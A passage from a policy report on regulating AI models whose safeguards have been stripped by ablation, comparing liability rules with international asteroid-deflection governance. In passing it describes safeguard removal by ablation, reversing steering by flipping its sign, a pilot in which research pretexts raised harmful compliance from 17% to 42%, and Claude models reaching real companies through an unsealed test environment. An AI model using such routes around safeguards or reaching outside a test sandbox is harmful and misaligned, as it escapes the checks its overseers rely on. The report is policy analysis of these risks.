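Lawyers could still argue that ablation makes the modifier a provider. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* treats the computing threshold as a rule of thumb and a significant change as the real test. On that reading, a regulator might say that stripping the safeguards from a model that already poses systemic risk raises the risk significantly. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original model's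 computing. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) adds that the Commission expects few current modifications to exceed that threshold. A company that sells a stripped model in Europe therefore has a strong case that it has none of a provider's duties.

The EU could close the gap by adding a second trigger. Anyone who removes the safeguards from a model with systemic risk and then supplies it to others would count as the provider of the modified version, however little computing power they used. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a modifier's duties cover only the modification. That limit would do little harm here, since the modification is the dangerous part. A harder problem is that thousands of hobbyists share models without safeguards for free and could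 not carry out a formal risk assessment, so the trigger might also have to depend on the number of users.

Hadley would also require the original developer to try to strip the safeguards from its own model before releasing the weights, and to publish the results. He knows of no major open-weight release that has come with such a test.

### Tools "primarily" for crime

The Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime requires its members to criminalise making, selling or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as breaking into computers. This applies only if the supplier intends somebody to use the program for such an offence. The convention exempts tools for authorised testing or protection of a computer system. A 2013 EU directive uses almost the same words.

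An ablated model may count as "adapted" for crime, because ablation makes it willing to help with crimes, but "primarily" is hard to satisfy when the model also writes fiction, summarises court files and answers every harmless question it answered before. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered a similar problem in 2009, when security professionals feared that a new law would make them criminals. It held that the maker must have intended criminal use, not merely made a program suitable for it, and that the intention must be visible from outside, for example in the program itself or in how the maker advertises it.

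British law is broader. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a program or data "believing that it is likely to be used" for a computer crime, whatever its main purpose. Model weights are data, so a person who gave a stripped model to a known hacker could be guilty even if everyone else used it lawfully.

The main American hacking statute bans trafficking in passwords but does not generally ban hacking tools. Prosecutors would more likely charge a supplier with conspiracy or with aiding a particular crime, and would have to link the supplier to that crime. All these laws concern offences against computers, so they do not cover a stripped model that explains how to cultivate a pathogen. Other laws, on weapons or terrorism, would have to cover it.

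### What American commitments cover

In early June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported on 5 August that the framework would exclude open models. The same day, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials were considering adding them. By 13 August the White House was preparing to add them, according to *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026). On 2 September Wright still described all open models as exempt.

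Outsiders could not check because the government had not published the framework, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that month. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, says the framework covers models at least as capable as today's most advanced ones. If that is right, adding open-weight models might change little for stripped copies, because many of the originals would fall short of the frontier and ablation doesn't make them more capable.

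There are respectable reasons for the exemption. In July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in an open letter that open weights let universities and small firms build on advanced models without paying frontier prices, and let more researchers look for flaws. Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face endorsed the letter, while Anthropic and OpenAI did not. All these companies had money at stake. But checking only closed models is odd, since a developer can withdraw a closed model after release but not an open one. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, objects that checking only closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies, TechCentral.ie reports. He wants the law to set out a predictable process.

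On 29 September six companies signed a separate accord with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up one term as "police yourselves". The six include Meta and Nvidia, which publish model weights, and Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face could bring a repository under these controls. But neither the Palo Alto start-up nor Z.ai signed, and commitments about a company's own controls do not bind outsiders who alter its models. As of December 2026, no federal commitment described in these reports applies to the sale of a stripped model.

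### Design, marketing or knowledge

A new rule would have to say what makes a supplier responsible for the harm customers do. The existing laws suggest three tests.

A *design* test, the kind in Hugging Face's policy, depends on what the supplier built the model to do. It gives researchers the most protection, because a tool built for studying refusal is not built for crime. It would cover a model fine-tuned on stolen passwords and working ransomware, but it would miss nearly all ablated models, which are not built for any particular crime.

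A *marketing* test judges suppliers by what they told customers the model was for. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the US Supreme Court held that a company that distributes a product with the aim of promoting copyright infringement is liable for the infringement that follows, even if the product has lawful uses. The evidence for such a test is public and easy to collect, but it can be ambiguous. The label "offensive cyber" doesn't establish that the model Hugging Face removed in October was meant for crime, because security professionals use "offensive" for attacks that a client has authorised, and the start-up in Palo Alto uses the full phrase for work it describes as lawful. Sellers can also avoid the test by choosing a less suggestive name.

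A *knowledge* test asks what the supplier knew about how people were using the model. Much depends on how specific the knowledge must be. Suppose a service has 500 customers, and each has an independent 1% chance of being a criminal. The chance that at least one of them is a criminal is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 99.3%

A seller can be almost certain that somebody is misusing the service and still be 99% sure that any given customer is honest. If general knowledge of misuse is enough for liability, hardly anyone could sell such a model, or many ordinary products, but if the law requires knowledge about a particular customer, most sellers will avoid liability. American courts lean towards requiring the more specific knowledge. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by knowing that the group behind it used their platforms.

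The test also applies very differently to repositories and inference providers. A repository can see that a model was downloaded but not how it is used afterwards, and the original developer sees even less (WYSU, 2026). An inference provider could see every request, but the start-up advertises that it does not retain what customers send or receive. Security firms have good reason to want this, because their requests may describe a client's weaknesses, but it also means the start-up will seldom learn anything that could make it liable. American courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but only if the person believed the fact was highly probable and took steps to avoid confirming it.

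The tests would treat some typical cases as follows:

| Case | Design | Marketing | Knowledge of a particular user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripped general model with a neutral description | Misses | Misses | Misses, unless somebody reports misuse |
| The same model, advertised for breaking into computers | Probably misses | Catches | Misses, unless somebody reports misuse |
| Model trained to write ransomware, sold as a research aid | Catches | Misses | Misses, unless somebody reports misuse |
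| Hosted model whose operator has watched a customer attack a hospital | Misses | Depends on the advertising | Catches |
| Hosted model whose operator keeps no records | Misses | Depends on the advertising | Mostly misses |

The last row is the most troubling, because it covers the easiest way for an unskilled person to use a powerful stripped model. A duty to investigate customers would deal with it better than a stricter test of what the seller knew. Hadley proposes that inference providers carry out proportionate checks on customers who run stripped models at scale. Asking customers what they want the model for would not be enough, because a good reason is easy to invent. In his pilot study, changing the stated reason for a request from causing harm to research raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Customers would find it harder to get around checks on their identity and on whether a security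 firm exists and has clients. A provider could also scan requests as they arrive and store only those that suggest an attack, though most of the people it flagged would be innocent.

Legislators can combine several tests. American copyright law bans a device for getting around copy protection if its maker designed it primarily for that, if it has little other commercial use, or if somebody knowingly markets it for that purpose. A similar rule for AI could make suppliers liable if they design or market their products for criminal use, and could require companies that host the most capable stripped models to check their customers. Weidmann could keep publishing his tool and a court could keep using an ablated model for its own cases, but the start-up would have to find out who its customers are.

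Such a rule would also push some business abroad. Hadley worries about a stripped frontier model running in a permissive country and open to anyone with an account. Payment companies and data centres in stricter countries could make such a service slower and less convenient by refusing to deal with it, but they could do nothing about copies people had already downloaded.

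## How asteroid deflection is governed and what carries over

A company that sells stripped models can move to a more permissive country. Asteroid defence has a different problem with borders, because the strip of ground where an asteroid might land can cross many countries, most of which have no rocket that could reach the asteroid. Governments have therefore made international arrangements for asteroids that don't exist for AI safety tools. These arrangements are good at producing warnings but much worse at settling who should act on them.

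### Separate groups for warning and planning

In February 2013 an asteroid about 19 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, and more than 1,000 people went to hospital. That December the UN General Assembly backed the creation of two groups. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) finds and tracks dangerous asteroids. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) works out what to do about them.

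Anyone with useful telescopes or expertise, including skilled amateurs, can join IAWN if they share what they find. Byers and Boley doubt that secrecy would work, because a first sighting rarely gives a reliable orbit and astronomers need colleagues elsewhere to look again. SMPAG admits only space agencies and similar public bodies that could contribute to a mission. Its members include the American, European, Russian and Chinese agencies. In October 2025, IAWN had 81 members and SMPAG had 20, according to SMPAG's *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025).

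SMPAG cannot give orders, and governments are free to ignore its proposals. Under its terms of reference (SMPAG, 2019), the steering committee decides almost everything by consensus, members take on no legal obligations, and each pays for its own work. Byers, Boley and Hook point out in *Planetary Defence Decision Tree* (2023) that one member could block a recommendation, though the others could keep meeting informally.

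The two groups do have agreed triggers, which SMPAG accepted in 2017:

| Action | Chance of impact | Size | Time before impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Over 1% | Over 10 m | Any |
| Planning starts on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 m | Up to 20 years |
| SMPAG starts planning missions | Over 1% | Over 50 m | Up to 50 years |

The 1% figure is a compromise between alarming people needlessly and warning them too late. Astronomers often know only how bright an asteroid looks. In that case, the trigger for missions is based on the assumption that the surface is dark. This is cautious because a dark asteroid has to be larger than a pale one to look equally bright.

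### Nuclear devices and the Security Council

A nuclear explosion is the most powerful way to deflect an asteroid, and also the one that international law restricts most. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids its members to put nuclear weapons in orbit, install them on celestial bodies or station them in space. SMPAG (2021) summarises its legal working group's view that a nuclear device meant for asteroids is still a weapon under this treaty because of what it can do, whatever its owner intends. Byers and Boley disagree, and compare the device to a kitchen knife, which is considered a weapon only when someone wields it with hostile intent.

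They think another treaty makes the dispute largely irrelevant. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans nuclear tests in space and "any other nuclear explosion" there. The negotiators added that phrase so that no state could get around the ban by calling an explosion peaceful. The treaty binds the United States, Russia, Britain and India, but not China or France. Kendal and colleagues see a little room for an exception, because the treaty was meant to protect the human environment from radioactivity and a deflection would take place far from Earth.

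The UN Security Council could authorise a nuclear deflection despite both treaties, since its binding resolutions override other agreements. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members. The Council can act fast when those five agree. For example, it passed its first resolution on the 11 September 2001 attacks the day after they happened. If a veto blocked a resolution, a state could go ahead and plead *necessity*, which excuses an illegal act only if nothing else could have averted a grave and imminent danger and the act did not seriously harm the essential interests of others. Byers and Boley see some value in the veto because it could also stop a reckless mission.

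A 2019 exercise shows the harm that disagreement might cause. The participants had eight years' warning of an imaginary asteroid heading for the Denver area. They sent six spacecraft to ram it, and three arrived. The collisions pushed most of the asteroid clear of Earth but broke off a 60-metre fragment that was going to hit New York. The participants had argued about whether to send a nuclear device as a backup but never decided, so they could not stop the fragment.

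### Who pays for a failed deflection

Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches a spacecraft must pay for any damage the craft does on Earth, even if nobody was at fault. For damage to other objects in space, it pays only if it was at fault. If a deflection only partly succeeds and moves the impact to another country, the asteroid does the damage and the spacecraft is only an indirect cause, but SMPAG's legal group thinks the launching state would ordinarily still have to pay. A successful plea of necessity would not remove that duty.

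Kendal and colleagues object that these rules discourage rescue, because a state that does nothing owes no compensation. Suppose an asteroid is certain to destroy a city in one country, and a second country can launch a mission with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of moving the impact to a city in a third country. The mission reduces the expected loss from one city to a tenth of a city, but the country that launches it takes on a 10% chance of owing compensation for a whole city. Byers and Boley view the rule more favourably, since it gives states a reason to be careful, though they accept that the damage could exceed what any state can pay. The Security Council could waive liability in advance.

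### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The triggers had their first real use in January 2025. A telescope in Chile had reported the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December, and astronomers soon calculated that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. IAWN waited until three separate centres agreed that the chance had passed 1% and issued its warning on 29 January, when the estimate was 1.3%. The UN's space office then notified every member state, as one of its officials recounts (Kofler, in *Near Earth Asteroids*). The area at risk ran from the eastern Pacific across northern South America and Africa to South Asia.

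Astronomers put the asteroid's width at 40 to 90 metres, so they couldn't tell whether it was above the 50-metre trigger for planning missions. SMPAG met on 31 January and 5 February, and both times concluded it was too early to recommend anything specific. The chance of impact peaked at 3.1% and had fallen to 0.004% by 24 February, 26 days after the warning.

A simplified example shows why it is normal for the estimated chance of impact to rise and then collapse. Suppose the asteroid is equally likely to pass through any point on a line 77 Earth-diameters long, with Earth somewhere on it. The chance of a hit is 1/77, or 1.3%. Better observations shorten the line to 32 diameters, and if Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 1/32, or 3.1%. Once the line is short enough to leave Earth out, the chance drops to almost nothing, even though the asteroid's path hasn't changed.

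Asteroid 2024 YR4 had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon for another year, until NASA (2026) ruled out an impact using two observations the James Webb Space Telescope made in February 2026. According to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*, most people had assumed that nobody would see the asteroid again until 2028.

### Nobody has the job

Kendal and colleagues were not reassured, writing that the public saw "the activation of a plan to make a plan". Several countries could attempt a deflection, but none has a clear mandate, and SMPAG notes in its work plan that no nation seems willing to take on the responsibility. Kendal and colleagues want a new agreement that would make some duties enforceable and leave room to negotiate each case. Under their guidelines, the regions most directly affected would have a right to request and receive help.

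The 2025 episode supports only part of this criticism. SMPAG had good reason to wait in February, since a few more weeks of observation were likely to clarify the risk, and did. It never had to pick a method or a country to launch the mission. But if the chance of impact had still been 3% when the asteroid faded from view in April, governments would have had to start building spacecraft or wait for better data, possibly until 2028, and nobody had agreed who would make that choice. Waiting would have made deflection harder, because by Byers and Boley's rule of thumb a push two years before impact has to be two and a half times as strong as one five years before.

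Countries could find it just as hard to agree on the direction of the push. In the scenario for a 2023 exercise, pushing the asteroid east was the shortest way to make it miss, but a push that fell short would have moved the point of impact across several countries in south-eastern Africa. Pushing it west meant moving the point of impact more than twice as far, but mostly over the Atlantic, with smaller populations at risk in the United States and Mexico. Byers and colleagues think a Security Council resolution might be the only legal way to impose such a risk on a country that objects.

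### What a comparison can prove

The comparison with AI safety tools below is this report's own reasoning, and such comparisons provide limited evidence. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and found that they use the comparison to borrow concepts, learn from failed policies and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These uses don't require the two technologies to be closely alike, but copying a policy from one to the other does. Finding out why a policy would not work for AI is also useful. However, nuclear weapons arrived only once, and history cannot show what would have happened under different rules.

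Asteroid defence offers even less evidence, because its arrangements have handled only one real warning and no real deflection. We can't tell from their record whether they would work for asteroids, let alone for AI. They are still a source of ideas, but each idea has to make sense for AI on its own merits.

### Separating detection from intervention

Because IAWN and SMPAG are separate, many people can help find asteroids without gaining control over the means of moving them. In AI, many outside groups could likewise test models for faults while far fewer held the tools that alter them. This works well for test results, because a group can report how easily a model loses its refusals and how capable it is after losing them without releasing the modified copy.

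Separating detection from modification works less well for AI safety tools, because a direction that detects a trait can often be used to change it. Asteroid surveys have the same flaw, as Sagan and Ostro recognised, but someone with an asteroid catalogue would still need a rocket to deflect one, while someone with a published direction and a downloaded model has everything they need to change the trait. The host of a model can keep the two functions apart by sharing the detector's readings and keeping the direction secret.

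Kendal and colleagues imagine a nuclear device that could explode only to defend the planet. The host of a steering service could try something similar by letting customers steer a trait only in the protective direction. The host would still need to test the results, since steering Llama 3.1 8B in either direction weakened its safeguards. The restriction also wouldn't stop anyone who runs the model privately, because they can reverse the steering by changing its sign.

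### Shared data and joint missions

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) can publish everything it knows because an asteroid does not change course in response, whereas attackers respond to what defenders publish. Full openness therefore works best for findings about accidents. Findings that would help an attacker need to be released more gradually, starting with hosts.

The treatment of false alarms carries over more easily. SMPAG's legal group concluded that a state is not liable under international law if it issues a careful forecast in good faith and the asteroid misses, but that it might be if it knowingly spreads false information. Researchers who report a fault in a commercial model could have similar protection, with the same exception. SMPAG's members also store their exercise results in a shared folder, in a common format, so they can check one another's work. AI testers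 would benefit from doing the same, because differences in method made early attack success rates barely comparable.

Joint deflection missions are more likely to succeed because they have extra spacecraft, and they let partners see for themselves that a deflector is not a disguised weapon. Extra copies of a tool such as a strong attacking model do not bring the same benefit, because each one is another that somebody could steal. Partners can still observe such tools directly. American and British evaluators have already tested Kimi K3 together, and a developer could let outsiders watch while it measures what a new tool can do.

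Missions can also endanger each other, or Earth. The asteroid Apophis, about 340 metres wide, will pass roughly 32,000 kilometres from Earth in April 2029, and many teams want to send spacecraft to it. Byers and Boley consider Apophis fairly safe to visit, but a craft that accidentally hit a less safe asteroid could push it into a keyhole and cause an impact years later. They want governments to consult SMPAG before licensing any asteroid mission. In 2025 SMPAG set up a group to study how the Apophis missions might interfere with each other. The equivalent for AI would be for an outside party to check that the test environment is properly sealed before a dangerous test. Such a check might have caught the open internet connection through which Claude models reached real companies.

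### Civilian lead

Byers and Boley want space agencies to lead any deflection. They argue that armed forces tend to prefer forceful methods, cooperate with fewer countries and take no part in IAWN or SMPAG. But armed forces have more money and political influence than space agencies, and they control the warheads in most nuclear states. Kendal and colleagues expect a mission to need military support, but want civilian agencies to represent it publicly and both civilians and the military to oversee dual-use technology.

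Civilians already hold most AI safety tools, but many of them work for companies that sell products, unlike the staff of a space agency. Whoever judges how dangerous a tool is should gain nothing from the answer, and that is the part of the principle worth keeping. A public testing body such as CAISI comes closer to this than a competing developer does. But it belongs to a government that may want such tools for its own purposes, so it should not be the only judge.

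### Agreed triggers

The triggers carry over best of all these features. SMPAG and IAWN set them years before any asteroid met them, so nobody could accuse the two groups of choosing a number to suit 2024 YR4. The first trigger also leads to only a small response. If astronomers' estimates are sound, 99 of every 100 asteroids with a 1% chance of impact will miss, so a warning at that level should require little more than meetings and telescope time.

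A workable system needs both triggers for action and someone with a mandate to act. Asteroid defence has the triggers but nobody with the mandate. The June 2026 order against Anthropic was almost the reverse, since the US government had the power to act but no published standard for when to use it.

Triggers for a new safety tool could use marginal risk in place of the chance of impact. For example, the owner might warn hosts if the tool let attackers complete 2 more harmful tasks per 100 than the best existing method, and limit it to vetted access if the figure reached 10. These numbers are only illustrations, and the lower one would be hard to measure. Suppose attackers succeed 10% of the time with the old method and 12% with the new one. With 100 attempts at each, the standard error of the difference is

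√(0.10 × 0.90/100 + 0.12 × 0.88/100) = 4.4 percentage points

which is more than twice the difference itself. With 5,000 attempts at each, it falls to about 0.6 points. A trigger therefore has to specify how many tests to run as well as the score that counts. IAWN's practice of waiting for three centres to agree would help here too, since one team's choice of tasks could easily move a score by 2 points.

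A trigger should also specify exactly what action must follow. Under its rule, SMPAG "should start" planning missions, and in February 2025 it discussed possible activities without planning any particular mission. That was sensible in the circumstances, but a developer under commercial pressure could use similarly loose wording to justify doing nothing.

### Delay until needed

Sagan and Ostro's advice to put off building a deflector does not suit AI safety tools in general, because people already use the models that need them. The advice can fail even for asteroids. In a 2021 exercise, participants had only six months' warning, and no spacecraft could have launched in time.

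Byers and colleagues offer a better lesson, stressing that decisions made before anyone finds a threatening asteroid determine what is possible afterwards. Governments can postpone building a deflector and still agree now on who may order its use. Similarly, a laboratory that has not yet built a stronger attacking model can already decide who would get it, who would check the tests and what result would make the laboratory keep it private. Such decisions require few resources and are easier to make fairly before anyone has a product to defend.

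### Where the comparison breaks

Deflecting an asteroid takes rockets and years of work (in the 2019 exercise, building the spacecraft alone took more than a year), while ablating a model takes a download and a few dollars' worth of computing. SMPAG's 20 members include most of the organisations that could deflect an asteroid, but an agreement among the 20 largest AI companies would leave out nearly everyone able to ablate a model. Some of the works Hatz reviewed propose controlling advanced chips the way governments control nuclear material. That might limit who can train a powerful model, but it would hardly affect ablation.

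Mistakes are also harder to correct with AI models than with asteroid deflection. If a first push falls short, there may be time for a second, and a spacecraft that slowly tows an asteroid with its own gravity can stop partway. Nobody can recall a model's weights after release, and Hatz reports that nuclear technology has no direct parallel to this irreversibility either.

The treaties carry over poorly as well. A rule about what a device can do, whatever its purpose, suits nuclear explosives because few countries have them. Applied to steering, it would ban protective uses along with harmful ones, since both rely on the same arithmetic. The rule makes more sense for a finished product, such as a stripped model with strong hacking skills. Liability without fault is harder to apply to AI than to rockets, because everyone can see which country launched a rocket, while a hobbyist can upload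 a stripped model under a false name. It would work better against companies that host models, though it might also deter them from offering useful safety tools, much as Kendal and colleagues fear it deters rescue missions. The Security Council could in theory treat a dangerous AI tool as a threat to peace, but the United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, could each veto the resolution.

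Finally, almost all governments want an asteroid to miss, even if they disagree about where to push it. They agree less about the risks of AI, and a country may gain from releasing a model that worries its rivals. The Baruch Plan was an American proposal after the Second World War to put atomic energy under international control. By one account that Hatz cites, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve America's lead. An international scheme that left the best safety tools with a few American companies would probably meet the same objection.

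The comparison is closest for hosted models, whose few operators can still withdraw a tool if something goes wrong. The developer of an open-weight model has that control only until it releases the weights, so any trigger or outside check has to come before the release.
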